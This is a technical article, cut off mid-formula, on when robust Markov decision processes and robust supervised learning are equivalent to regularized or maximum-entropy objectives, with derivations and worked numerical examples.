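# The equivalence between robust Markov decision processes and regularized or maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

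## Robust and regularized Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. It is the basic problem of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Solving an MDP requires a reward function and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. In practice, both are estimates from limited data or simplifications, so a policy that is best for the model can do badly in the real system.

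In a robust MDP, the modeller specifies a set of models that could be true, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return across them. A regularized MDP keeps the single estimated model and subtracts a penalty from the objective, usually one that discourages the agent from always choosing the same action. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for acting randomly, is the best-known case. The two problems are often equivalent, although they have different origins and one concerns a hostile environment while the other concerns the shape of the policy. When they are equivalent, the penalty exactly equals the return that the policy would lose if an adversary chose the worst model in the set.

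### The Markov decision process

An MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set A of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), a starting distribution, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state, and stationary if it depends only on the current state. The goal is a large return, which is the expected sum of rewards with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, so that later rewards count for less. The value function v(s) is the return from starting in s.

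The main tool for computing values is the Bellman operator, which turns any guess v about the values into a new guess:

[Tv](s) = Σₐ π(a|s) q(s,a), where q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′), summed over next states s′.

The Bellman operator for a policy π updates a guess of the value function by setting each state's value to the expected reward from one step plus γ times the expected old guess at the next state. Each application multiplies the largest gap between two guesses by at most γ, so repeated application converges to a single fixed point, the true value function of π. To find the best policy, one replaces the average over actions with a maximum. An average never exceeds its largest term, so an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy.

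Most of what follows uses a three-state example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026). From state s₀, the agent moves either to a good state G, where the reward is 1, or to a bad state B, where the reward is 0, and from either it returns to s₀. Action 1 leads to G with probability p, and action 2 leads to G with probability 1 − p. If the agent plays action 1 with probability x, it reaches G with probability g = xp + (1 − x)(1 − p), and the value of s₀ is γg/(1 − γ²). With p = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, this value is 3.32 if the agent always plays action 2 and 1.42 if it always plays action 1.

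The return can also be written as the sum of μ(s,a) r(s,a) over all state-action pairs. Here μ(s,a) is the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each pair. It equals the sum over t of γ^t times the probability of being at that pair at step t. In the example, the discounted number of visits to G is 3.32 under the better action, and each visit gives a reward of 1. The occupancy measure depends on the transition probabilities but not on the rewards, so the return is linear in the rewards. This makes an adversary who changes rewards much easier to analyse than one who changes transitions.

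### Robust MDPs and rectangular sets

Let U be the uncertainty set, the collection of models (P,r) from which the adversary may choose. It usually surrounds a nominal model, the agent's best estimate. The robust MDP is the problem

max over π of min over (P,r) in U of the return of π under (P,r).

The order matters: the agent commits to a policy, and the adversary answers with a model.

The problem is intractable when U is unrestricted. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, recall that even evaluating one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in reasonable time on all large instances. The best policies may also need to randomize and remember the whole history. The problem is hard partly because the return contains products of transition probabilities from successive states, so it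 is not a convex function of the model. It is also hard because uncertainty can be coupled across states. For example, if the weather is unknown and affects transitions in many states, the weather that hurts the agent most in one state may help it in another. The adversary then has to consider all the states together, so the Bellman recursion, which works state by state, gives the wrong answer.

Rectangularity removes the coupling by letting the adversary choose independently in each state (s-rectangular) or for each state-action pair ((s,a)-rectangular). In *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, Suilen and Pérez (2026) distinguish these cases by labelling every uncertain transition with a variable. If no two state-action pairs share a variable, the set is (s,a)-rectangular. If actions share a variable only within the same state, the set is still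 s-rectangular. If two different states share a variable, the set is neither.

In the rectangular cases a robust Bellman operator works. It is the ordinary one with a minimum in front:

[Tv](s) = min over the models allowed at s of Σₐ π(a|s) [r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)].

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, showed that dynamic programming works for s-rectangular uncertainty sets. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that if rewards may depend on the next state, s-rectangular sets, which include the (s,a)-rectangular ones, are the only sets for which dynamic programming evaluates policies correctly. Dynamic programming requires a single model that is worst in every state at once, and only rectangular sets always contain one. When rewards don't depend on the next state, some non-rectangular sets also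 work, but they give the same answer as the smallest rectangular set containing them.

Tractable robust MDPs can still be difficult to solve. For uncertainty sets described by linear inequalities, Suilen and Pérez place the problem of deciding whether some policy guarantees at least a given value in NP if the sets are (s,a)-rectangular, but only in PSPACE, which contains NP, if they are s-rectangular. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would also solve parity games in polynomial time, which is a long-standing open problem.

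The choice between the two kinds of set affects which policies are optimal. In the three-state example, let the agent know only that p lies between 0 and 1. The same p governs both actions in s₀, so the set is s-rectangular. Every deterministic policy guarantees nothing, because the agent never reaches G if it always plays action 1 and p = 0, or always plays action 2 and p = 1. The optimal policy is to choose between the actions by tossing a fair coin, which reaches G half the time whatever p is and guarantees a value of 2.37.

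Randomizing helps because, as Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018) point out, the adversary must commit to the transitions in a state before it sees which action the agent takes. If the set is (s,a)-rectangular instead, the adversary can choose the transitions for each action separately and send both actions to B, so every policy earns zero and randomizing no longer helps. An (s,a)-rectangular problem always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. In s-rectangular problems with convex sets, a stationary policy is still enough, but it may have to be random. The (s,a)-rectangular version is also more pessimistic, since it allows the adversary combinations of transitions that the original uncertainty set ruled out.

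### Regularized MDPs

Randomness appears in regularized MDPs for a reason that has nothing to do, at first sight, with adversaries. By the late 2010s many successful algorithms carried an entropy or divergence term, each with its own derivation. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, brought them under one definition. Take a strongly convex function Ω of the action probabilities in a state (one that curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and subtract it inside the Bellman operator:

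[Tv](s) = Σₐ π(a|s) q(s,a) − Ω(π(·|s)).

The convex conjugate of a function f is f*(y), the maximum over x of x·y − f(x). Here x is a vector of action probabilities, so the best regularized value in a state is Ω*(q), the conjugate of Ω evaluated at the vector of q-values. Ω* behaves like a smoothed maximum, and its gradient at q is the unique policy that attains this value. The regularized operators remain contractions with factor γ, so the usual algorithms still apply. Most practical work uses one of three regularizers.

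| Regularizer | Ω(π) | Smoothed maximum Ω*(q) | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative Shannon entropy | Σ π(a) ln π(a) | ln Σ exp q(a) | softmax: proportional to exp q(a) |
| KL divergence to a reference policy d | Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/d(a)) | ln Σ d(a) exp q(a) | proportional to d(a) exp q(a) |
| Negative Tsallis entropy | ½(‖π‖₂² − 1) | more involved | sparsemax: the point of the simplex nearest to q |

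Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning uses Shannon entropy as its regularizer. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy. When the reference is uniform, the divergence equals the negative entropy plus a constant, so both regularizers give the same policy. Tsallis entropy can assign poor actions zero probability. For two actions with q-values 1 and 0, the softmax policy given by Shannon entropy chooses the worse action 27 per cent of the time, while the sparsemax policy given by Tsallis entropy never chooses it. In applications, a coefficient τ, called the temperature, multiplies the regularizer Ω and sets the strength of the penalty.

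The optimal policy for a regularized problem is generally not optimal for the original one. Geist and colleagues show that if the regularizer Ω lies between L and M, this policy's unregularized return is at most (M − L)/(1 − γ) below the best possible. For Shannon entropy at temperature τ, the numerator is τ ln|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, the loss is at most about 0.69. The bound limits the loss from regularization but does not show any benefit. Someone might accept the loss for the sake of exploration or stable learning. Robustness would be a better reason, if the penalty could be shown to provide it.

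Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) observe in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* that the regularized value of a policy is its ordinary value with the expected reward in each state lowered by Ω. Because Ω is not linear in the action probabilities, no fixed reward table produces this reduction, so the change in the rewards has to depend on the policy. An adversary who chooses the rewards after the policy is fixed makes this kind of change, which suggests how regularization and robustness are connected.

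### The one-step identity

The support function σ(y) of a set C is the largest inner product c·y over all c in C. It is the conjugate of the function that is zero on C and infinite outside it. The dual norm of a norm ‖·‖ is the support function of its unit ball, so ‖y‖\* is the maximum of u·y over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. The Euclidean norm L2 is its own dual. The L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) and the L∞ norm (the largest absolute value) are dual to each other.

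Now take a single state and a single step. The nominal rewards form a vector r₀ with one entry per action, and the adversary may replace it with any r₀ + δ for which ‖δ‖ ≤ α. The agent plays action probabilities π. Its worst expected reward is

min π·(r₀ + δ) = π·r₀ + min π·δ,

since r₀ does not depend on the adversary's choice. A ball is symmetric, so δ is allowed whenever −δ is, and the minimum of π·δ is minus its maximum. Writing δ = αu with ‖u‖ ≤ 1 turns that maximum into α times the maximum of π·u, which by definition is α‖π‖\*. Hence

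**min over ‖δ‖ ≤ α of π·(r₀ + δ) = π·r₀ − α‖π‖\*.**

The robust problem on the left equals the regularized problem on the right exactly, for every π. If the set R of reward changes is not a ball, the same argument gives the penalty σ(−π), where σ is the support function of R. Derman and colleagues extend the identity to multi-step problems and to uncertain transitions, where the penalty also involves the value function.

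The penalty's effect on the policy depends on the shape of the ball. Suppose two actions have nominal rewards 1 and 0.8, and the radius is α = 0.5.

| Reward ball | Penalty | Best policy | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞: each reward may shift by 0.5 | 0.5 for every policy | always action 1 | 0.50 |
| L2: Euclidean length of the shift at most 0.5 | 0.5 × ‖π‖₂ | 65% action 1, 35% action 2 | 0.56 |
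| L1: shifts add up to at most 0.5 | 0.5 × the larger probability | 50% each | 0.65 |

The L∞ ball is (s,a)-rectangular because the adversary can lower both rewards fully at once. The penalty is the L1 norm of the policy, which is always 1, so the agent gains nothing by mixing. Under the L1 ball, the adversary has a limited total reduction to divide between the rewards and applies it to the action the agent plays most, so an even split is the best defence. The L2 ball lies between these two cases. Its worst-case shift is proportional to the policy, and against the 65–35 mixture it lowers both rewards to 0.56. The agent then has no reason to prefer either action, as expected at the solution of a two-player game.

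Robustness to reward changes therefore penalizes concentrated policies, provided the adversary must divide a limited budget of changes across actions. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022) describe this norm penalty as similar in spirit to entropy regularization in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*. Both the L2 norm and the negative entropy are smallest at the uniform policy, but they are different functions, and a Euclidean ball of rewards does not yield softmax.

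### Three meanings of "equivalence"

Authors use the word "equivalence" for claims of quite different strength, and the two-action example is enough to separate them.

The strongest claim is that the worst-case return of every policy π equals its regularized return. The one-step identity is a claim of this kind. If such a claim holds, the regularized return is a guarantee for any policy, even a partly trained one, and both problems have the same solutions.

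A weaker claim is that the two problems have the same optimal policy. Consider again the L2 ball with α = 0.5. The same 65–35 mixture solves this robust problem and the Tsallis-regularized problem at temperature 0.68. But the Tsallis objective at that mixture is 1.08, which is more than the nominal reward of either action, while the guaranteed reward is 0.56. The regularized value would therefore be a badly misleading estimate of the worst case. The temperature at which the policies match also depends on the rewards. If the nominal reward of action 2 drops from 0.8 to 0.5, the robust agent always plays action 1, but the Tsallis agent at the old temperature still plays action 2 about 13 per cent of the time. The policies agree again if the temperature is lowered to 0.5, but finding that value requires solving the robust problem.

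The third claim is only that the regularized return is a lower bound on the worst-case return, and it may be far below it. In the example, π·r₀ − 0.5 is a valid lower bound for the L2 ball because the L2 norm of a probability vector is at most 1. Maximizing this bound leads the agent to play action 1 all the time. That policy guarantees 0.50, as the bound implies, but another policy would guarantee 0.56. Bounds of this kind arise when the uncertainty set is replaced with a larger, more convenient one. Ho and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of the transition sets used by Derman and colleagues, which include "probabilities" that are negative or do not sum to one. The resulting policies can therefore be more cautious than the real uncertainty warrants.

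## Regularization as robustness in supervised learning, 1997 to 2020

Researchers in statistics and optimization worked out the connection between penalties and adversaries in supervised learning well before it reached reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, a program fits a rule to examples with known answers. This is a single-step decision problem, so it has no transitions. The adversary corrupts the training data instead of the rewards, and the penalty applies to the weights of the fitted rule instead of the action probabilities.

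### Least squares with errors in the data

Linear regression predicts a target as a weighted sum of features. The data form a matrix X with one row per example and one column per feature, the targets form a vector y, and the weights form a vector w. Least squares picks the w that minimizes the length of the residual, y − Xw. Small errors in X can change this w greatly. The usual remedy is ridge (or Tikhonov) regularization, which minimizes the squared length of the residual plus a multiple of the squared length of w.

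*Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data* (El Ghaoui and Lebret, 1997) instead assumes that X and y contain errors within a given bound, and minimizes the worst-case length of the residual. Suppose first that only X is uncertain and that the true matrix is X + Δ, with ‖Δ‖_F ≤ ρ. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Fix w and write r = y − Xw. The adversary turns the residual into r − Δw. By the triangle inequality its length is at most ‖r‖₂ + ‖Δw‖₂, and ‖Δw‖₂ is at most ρ‖w‖₂. The adversary can reach this limit. If u is the unit vector in the direction of r, the choice Δ = −ρuwᵀ/‖w‖₂ adds exactly ρ‖w‖₂u to the residual. Hence

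**max over ‖Δ‖_F ≤ ρ of ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖₂ = ‖y − Xw‖₂ + ρ‖w‖₂.**

If the bound covers the errors in X and y jointly, the same argument applied to the longer vector (w, −1) gives the penalty ρ√(‖w‖₂² + 1).

The one-step identity for rewards needed only the definition of the dual norm, because expected reward is linear in the adversary's choice. Here the loss is itself a norm, so the adversary must also be able to lengthen the residual without changing its direction. Otherwise the triangle inequality is strict, and the penalty is larger than the increase in loss the adversary can cause.

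Because the equality holds for every w, the robust and regularized objectives are the same function. Ridge regression, which squares both terms, has a weaker relation to the robust problem. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the robust weights are also the ridge weights for the coefficient ρ‖r‖₂/‖w‖₂, but this coefficient depends on the solution. El Ghaoui and Lebret's method computes it from the error bound, with about as much computation as one singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorization. Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues formulated a similar problem the same year in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties* (1997). They objected to existing methods because, without an explicit bound on the errors, a method may guard against more uncertainty than anyone believes is present.

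### Separate bounds for each feature

The Lasso is a form of regression that penalizes the L1 norm of the weights and tends to set many of them to exactly zero. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, found the data errors that correspond to it. They let the adversary add an error δⱼ to each column of X, with ‖δⱼ‖₂ ≤ cⱼ and no joint limit across columns. The new residual is r − Σ wⱼδⱼ, whose length is at most ‖r‖₂ + Σ cⱼ|wⱼ|. The adversary attains this by moving every column along u, by cⱼ in whichever direction lengthens the residual. The worst case is therefore

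‖y − Xw‖₂ + Σ cⱼ|wⱼ|,

and with equal bounds c this is the Lasso penalty c‖w‖₁. The result has since become textbook material, for instance in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026).

The proof requires that the adversary can use its full allowance on every column at once, and that the same norm bounds the columns and measures the residual. Xu and colleagues relaxed the first condition by limiting some norm of the vector of column norms. The penalty is then the dual of that norm, applied to w. Limiting the Euclidean norm of the vector gives the Frobenius ball and recovers El Ghaoui and Lebret's penalty.

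Independent bounds also gave an L1 penalty in the reward problem, where it was constant. Here the penalty changes the solution, and a feature keeps a nonzero weight only if no allowed error could make it irrelevant.

The Lasso's robustness to bounded errors in the features does not make it robust to changes in the training set. Xu and colleagues also proved that an algorithm that favours sparse solutions cannot be stable, where a stable algorithm is one whose output barely changes when one training example is removed.

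### A worked example

Consider a regression problem with four examples and two features. Feature 1 has the values (1, 1, −1, −1), feature 2 has (1, −1, 1, −1), and the targets are (3.5, 0.5, −2.5, −1.5). Least squares gives the weights 2 and 0.5 and misses every target by 1, so the residual has length 2. Suppose the data contain errors, with either total Frobenius norm at most 1 or length at most 1 in each column.

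| Fit | Weights | Residual on the recorded data | Worst case, total error ≤ 1 | Worst case, each column ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 2.00, 0.50 | 2.00 | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| L2 penalty | 1.44, 0.36 | 2.31 | 3.79 | 4.11 |
| L1 penalty (Lasso) | 1.35, 0 | 2.58 | 3.94 | 3.94 |

Each penalized fit is the best one against its own adversary but is somewhat less accurate on the recorded data. The L2 penalty shrinks both weights by 28 per cent. Ridge regression gives the same weights when its coefficient is 1.56, which could not have been guessed from the error bound of 1.

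The L1 penalty sets the weight of feature 2 to zero. At the Lasso solution, the adversary can make that column useless for reducing the residual by moving it 0.77, which is within the bound of 1. Doing the same to feature 1 requires a move of exactly 1, so feature 1 keeps a reduced but nonzero weight.

### Support vector machines

A linear support vector machine assigns an example x to one of two classes, labelled +1 and −1, by the sign of w·x + b. Its training loss, the hinge loss, is max(0, 1 − label × (w·x + b)), which is zero when the example is on the correct side by a sufficient margin and otherwise grows linearly with the shortfall. The standard method adds a penalty on the norm of w to this loss.

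*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) limits the adversary's total movement of the training set. The adversary may move each example by δᵢ as long as the lengths ‖δᵢ‖ sum to at most c. Each move raises the loss on that example by at most ‖w‖ × ‖δᵢ‖, so the total loss rises by at most c‖w‖. The adversary can reach this bound by moving one misclassified example a distance c, since the loss on that example rises throughout the move. The worst-case hinge loss is therefore the ordinary loss plus c‖w‖. For a general norm penalty, the lengths ‖δᵢ‖ are measured in the dual norm.

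The argument holds only if every choice of w and b misclassifies some example, meaning that no linear rule separates the two classes perfectly. If one does, the penalty is only an upper bound. Suppose every example has a score of at least 2, with equality for one of them, and c‖w‖ = 1.5. The adversary uses 1 unit to bring that example to the point where loss begins, so the worst-case loss is 0.5 instead of 1.5. This exception matters in practice because many users replace the raw features with those of a Gaussian kernel, which always makes the training data separable, and the equality can then fail.

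Earlier work on robust classification assumed that the adversary could move each example independently. The smallest uncertainty set of this kind that contains every perturbation allowed by a shared budget c lets the m examples move by a total of mc, so the penalty can be m times as large. Xu and colleagues blamed this for making those methods too conservative. The same independence makes (s,a)-rectangular sets pessimistic.

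Different uncertainty sets can lead to the same penalty. Xu and colleagues' theorem gives c‖w‖ whether the adversary may divide the budget among all the examples or must use it on just one. A penalty alone is therefore not enough to identify the errors the adversary is allowed to make.

They also used the equivalence to explain why regularized classifiers work on new data. They paired test examples with training examples that have the same label and lie within distance c. As the samples grow, the share of test examples that can be paired approaches one, so the test set becomes almost a slightly shifted copy of the training set. The penalty bounds the extra loss from the shift. This gave a new proof that the method is consistent, without relying on the usual measures of complexity for the set of candidate rules.

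### When the penalty is exact and when it is a bound

Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, determined which combinations of loss and error set give an exact penalty in regression. For any closed, bounded set of errors, adding the largest loss that Δw could have by itself as a penalty gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The penalty is exact if the bound equals the worst-case loss for all residuals and weights.

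In the table below, the Lp norm is the pth root of the sum of the pth powers of the absolute values of a vector's entries, and q\* satisfies 1/q + 1/q\* = 1. The factor k(p,q) is m^(1/p − 1/q) if p ≤ q, and 1 otherwise. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its principal directions.

| Loss | Allowed errors Δ | Penalty | Exact if and only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| any norm g | g(Δw) ≤ λh(w) for all w, where h is a norm | λh(w) | always |
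| Lp | Lq norm of all entries ≤ λ | λ k(p,q) × the Lq\* norm of w | p is 1, q or ∞ |
| Lp | Lq norm of the singular values ≤ λ | λ k(p,2) × the L2 norm of w | p is 1, 2 or ∞ |
| Lp | Lq norm of each row ≤ λ | λ m^(1/p) × the Lq\* norm of w | p is 1 or ∞ |

The Frobenius ball with least squares is the case p = q = 2 of the second row, and the Lasso is an instance of the first. Since h in the first row can be any norm, one can justify any norm penalty by defining the error set to fit it. An equivalence is therefore weak evidence for the penalty unless there is an independent reason to expect errors of that shape. Bertsimas and Copenhaver offer such a reason for the Lasso. They derive the same column-wise set by starting from the number of nonzero weights, for which the L1 norm is usually a substitute.

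Equality fails for a least-squares loss when each entry of X can be off by at most λ. The adversary can then shift each component of the residual by up to λ‖w‖₁. The longest shifts go to the corners of a cube and have length √m λ‖w‖₁, but the residual seldom points towards a corner. The true penalty lies between λ‖w‖₁ and √m λ‖w‖₁, which differ by a factor of ten with m = 100 examples. In the worked example with λ = 0.5, the upper bound on the worst-case loss is the Lasso objective. At the Lasso weights this bound is 3.94, while the true worst case is 3.78. At the least-squares weights the residual happens to point at a corner, so the bound of 4.50 is exact.

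Tuning the size of the penalty does not always fix this mismatch. Bertsimas and Copenhaver constructed examples in which the robust solution does not solve the regularized problem for any positive coefficient. In such cases, the two problems can have different kinds of solution.

### Uncertain distributions

In the 2010s much of this work moved from errors in individual examples to errors in the distribution they come from. Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the worst expected loss over all distributions in a ball around the empirical distribution, which gives each of the m training examples weight 1/m. The corresponding regularization penalty depends on the distance used to define the ball.

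The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into another. Consider a linear rule with a loss whose slope with respect to the prediction is at most L, and let the adversary move inputs but not labels. Moving an input by a distance d changes the prediction by at most d‖w‖\*, and the loss by at most Ld‖w‖\*. If the average distance is at most ε, the expected loss rises by at most

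εL‖w‖\*.

More generally, the penalty is ε times the Lipschitz constant of the loss, the greatest rate at which the loss changes. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) developed this connection between Wasserstein balls and norm or Lipschitz penalties.

The bound is exact if inputs may take any value and the loss keeps its maximum slope far from the data, as absolute error and hinge loss do. The adversary moves a fraction ε/D of the probability a distance D, and lets D grow. Perfectly separable classes are no longer an exception for support vector machines, because the distance an example can move before its loss rises becomes negligible compared with D. This worst case is implausible, since it places a tiny share of the data arbitrarily far away. If the features have a limited range, the penalty is again only an upper bound.

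Gao and Chen (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, showed that for a broad class of losses that are not linear in the data, Wasserstein robustness is asymptotically equivalent to a penalty on the norm of the loss's gradient. This is expected, since moving a data point a short distance changes a smooth loss by roughly the gradient times that distance. They applied the penalty to training generative adversarial networks, a type of neural network for producing images, where exact formulas are unavailable.

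With a divergence ball, the adversary can only reweight the existing examples, because divergences such as KL or chi-square are infinite if the new distribution puts any weight outside the data. Let the new weights on the m examples be (1 + tᵢ)/m, where the tᵢ sum to zero and their mean square, which is the chi-square divergence, is at most κ². The expected loss rises by the average of tᵢ times the deviation of the ith loss from the mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this increase is at most κ times the standard deviation of the losses. The adversary attains this bound, which is then the penalty, by making tᵢ proportional to the deviation, as long as no weight becomes negative.

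Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, used this relation in the opposite direction. Penalizing variance directly balances a good average against unreliable estimates, but the objective is generally not convex and so is hard to minimize. The worst case over reweightings of convex losses is always convex, so Duchi and Namkoong minimized that instead. They proved faster convergence than ordinary training in some settings and obtained better test performance on several classification problems.

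The two kinds of ball can rank the same fits differently. In the worked example, the least-squares fit has a squared error of 1 on every data point, so reweighting cannot increase its mean squared error. The Lasso fit has a mean squared error of 1.67, which reweighting raises to 2.54 for κ = 0.5. But least squares was the most vulnerable of the three fits to errors in the features.

### From losses to value functions

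Derman and Mannor (2020), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the Wasserstein argument to MDPs with uncertain transitions. They assumed that the agent has data from n episodes, each with its own transition model drawn from an unknown distribution. Counting the transitions in episode i gives an estimated model p̂ᵢ. The empirical distribution gives each p̂ᵢ weight 1/n, and the adversary may pick any distribution over models within Wasserstein distance α of this empirical distribution.

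For every policy and every starting state, the worst-case expected value then satisfies

average of v(p̂ᵢ) ≥ worst-case value ≥ average of v(p̂ᵢ) − κα,

where v(p̂ᵢ) is the policy's value under the ith model. The number κ, which has nothing to do with the κ of the divergence ball, depends on the policy and the state. It is at most βγR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward in absolute value and β is a constant that depends on the choice of norm. The proof uses the same idea as in regression: a small change in the model can change the value only so much, and κ limits the rate. But the result is a lower bound, the weakest of the three kinds of equivalence.

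In regression, the weights directly give the rate at which the loss changes with the data. A policy's value is a much more complicated function of the transition probabilities, since each further step multiplies in another transition probability. Derman and Mannor define κ as the largest dual norm of any vector at which the convex conjugate of this function is finite. No formula for the conjugate is available, so, as Derman and colleagues later observed, only the upper bound on κ can be used in practice.

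That upper bound is the same for every policy, so subtracting it does not change how the policies rank. The best policy is still the one with the highest average value over the estimated models. The bound provides a guarantee for that policy but does not lead the agent to choose a more robust one.

The guarantee is also loose. With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and β = 1, the upper bound on κ is 90, although no policy can earn more than 10. In the three-state example of the previous section, the best policy has a nominal value of 3.32, and the lower bound drops below zero once α exceeds 0.037, even though returns in that example can never be negative. If only the chance of reaching the good state is uncertain, the value changes by about 2.4 per unit of L1 change in the transition probabilities, while the bound allows for nearly forty times as much.

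Computing the average requires evaluating the policy once for each estimated model, so the computing time grows at least in proportion to the number of episodes. Derman and colleagues considered this impractical. For large state spaces, Derman and Mannor proved a similar lower bound for values approximated by a linear function of features, but they gave no explicit limit for its constant.

Derman and Mannor also showed how to choose the radius α so that, with high probability, the worst-case value does not exceed the policy's true expected value on new episodes. The required radius shrinks roughly as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of observed transitions from a state and d is the number of states times the number of actions. Halving the radius therefore takes 64 times as much data for three states and two actions, and about a trillion times as much for ten states and four actions. They left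 open how tight their bound is and whether it is connected to the policy regularizers already used in reinforcement learning algorithms.

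## Maximum entropy as a game against an adversary, 2004 to 2019

Derman and Mannor left open whether policy regularizers are related to robustness, but earlier work on maximum entropy had already partly answered the question. Statisticians had known since the 1970s that maximizing entropy solves a game against an adversary. In that game, one player forecasts outcomes and the other chooses their distribution, so the result concerned predictions, not rewards. Researchers later extended it to sequences of actions, then to payoffs, and finally to the rewards of an MDP.

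### Forecasting under log loss

When the known facts fit many probability distributions, the maximum entropy principle selects the distribution P with the greatest Shannon entropy, H(P) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x). Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, note that the rationale for this principle has often been controversial. They develop a game-theoretic justification that goes back at least to Flemming Topsøe in 1979.

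A forecaster announces a probability q(x) for each outcome x. The opponent, Nature, picks the true distribution P from a known set Γ. If x occurs, the forecaster incurs the log loss −ln q(x), which is large when q(x) is small. With logarithms to base 2, this loss is essentially the number of bits used to encode x in a code designed for q, so the same game describes compressing data from an unknown source.

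Suppose Γ contains every distribution that gives some quantities t(x) the known averages τ. Under mild conditions, the member with the greatest entropy has the form p\*(x) = exp(α₀ + α·t(x)). Its log loss is −α₀ − α·t(x), which is linear in t(x), so a forecaster who announces p\* has the same expected loss, −α₀ − α·τ, whichever P in Γ Nature picks. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss if Nature picks p\*, because expected log loss is smallest when the forecast equals the true distribution. So p\* minimizes the worst-case expected log loss, and the minimum is the entropy of p\*.

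For example, let the outcome be 0, 1 or 2, with a known average of 10/7. The maximum-entropy distribution assigns these outcomes probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Its log loss on outcome x is log₂7 − x bits, so its average loss is 1.38 bits whichever distribution Nature chooses with that average. A forecast of 25, 7 and 68 per cent has the same average outcome, but its average loss is 2.4 bits if Nature never produces a 0.

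Grünwald and Dawid extended the result to other losses. They define the entropy of P as the smallest expected loss that a forecaster who knows P can achieve. Under regularity conditions, maximizing this entropy over a convex Γ gives the decision with the smallest worst-case expected loss. For the Brier score, the squared distance between forecast and outcome, the entropy is 1 − Σ P(x)², which is twice the Tsallis entropy. Choosing an entropy therefore amounts to choosing a loss. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether anyone should maximize entropy. They warn that worst-case decisions have their own problems, and that maximizing entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise probabilities given new evidence.

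### Causal entropy

In an MDP, states and actions alternate, and an agent cannot react to states it has not yet reached. Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, adapted the principle to this setting. The theorems appear in a shorter work, *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010). Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty of each action given only what the agent has observed by then:

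H(A‖S) = Σₜ H(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁).

The main application was inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers a reward function from demonstrations. The observer knows the transition probabilities and the average values of some features f(s,a) along the demonstrated paths. Many policies reproduce those averages, and the principle selects the one with the greatest causal entropy. Ziebart and colleagues showed that it satisfies

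Q(s,a) = θ·f(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s,a), π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

The weights θ are the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the averages, and θ·f(s,a) acts as a reward. The policy then solves the maximum-entropy reinforcement learning problem with this reward at temperature 1.

They also proved that predicting actions one at a time with this policy minimizes the worst-case log loss when Nature may choose any behaviour with the right feature averages. Maximizing the joint entropy of states and actions does not give this guarantee. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that joint entropy also counts the randomness of the transitions, so maximizing it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Suppose two actions have the same expected reward, but the first has a certain outcome and the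 second leads to one of two final states with equal probability. The causal-entropy policy picks each action half the time, while the joint-entropy policy picks the second two-thirds of the time.

Grünwald and Dawid's theorem and its causal extension both protect a forecaster against an adversary who chooses the behaviour to be forecast. The transitions and rewards stay fixed. Inverse reinforcement learning does offer a guarantee about returns, but it comes from matching the demonstrator's feature averages. If the true reward is linear in the features, every policy that matches those averages gets exactly the same return as the demonstrator, whatever its entropy.

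### An exponential price for changing payoffs

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, moved the adversary from forecasts to payoffs. They began with an agent whose capacity to deliberate is limited. It has a default policy p₀, and departing from the default has an information cost. With a payoff U(x) for each action x, the agent maximizes

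Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) KL(p‖p₀),

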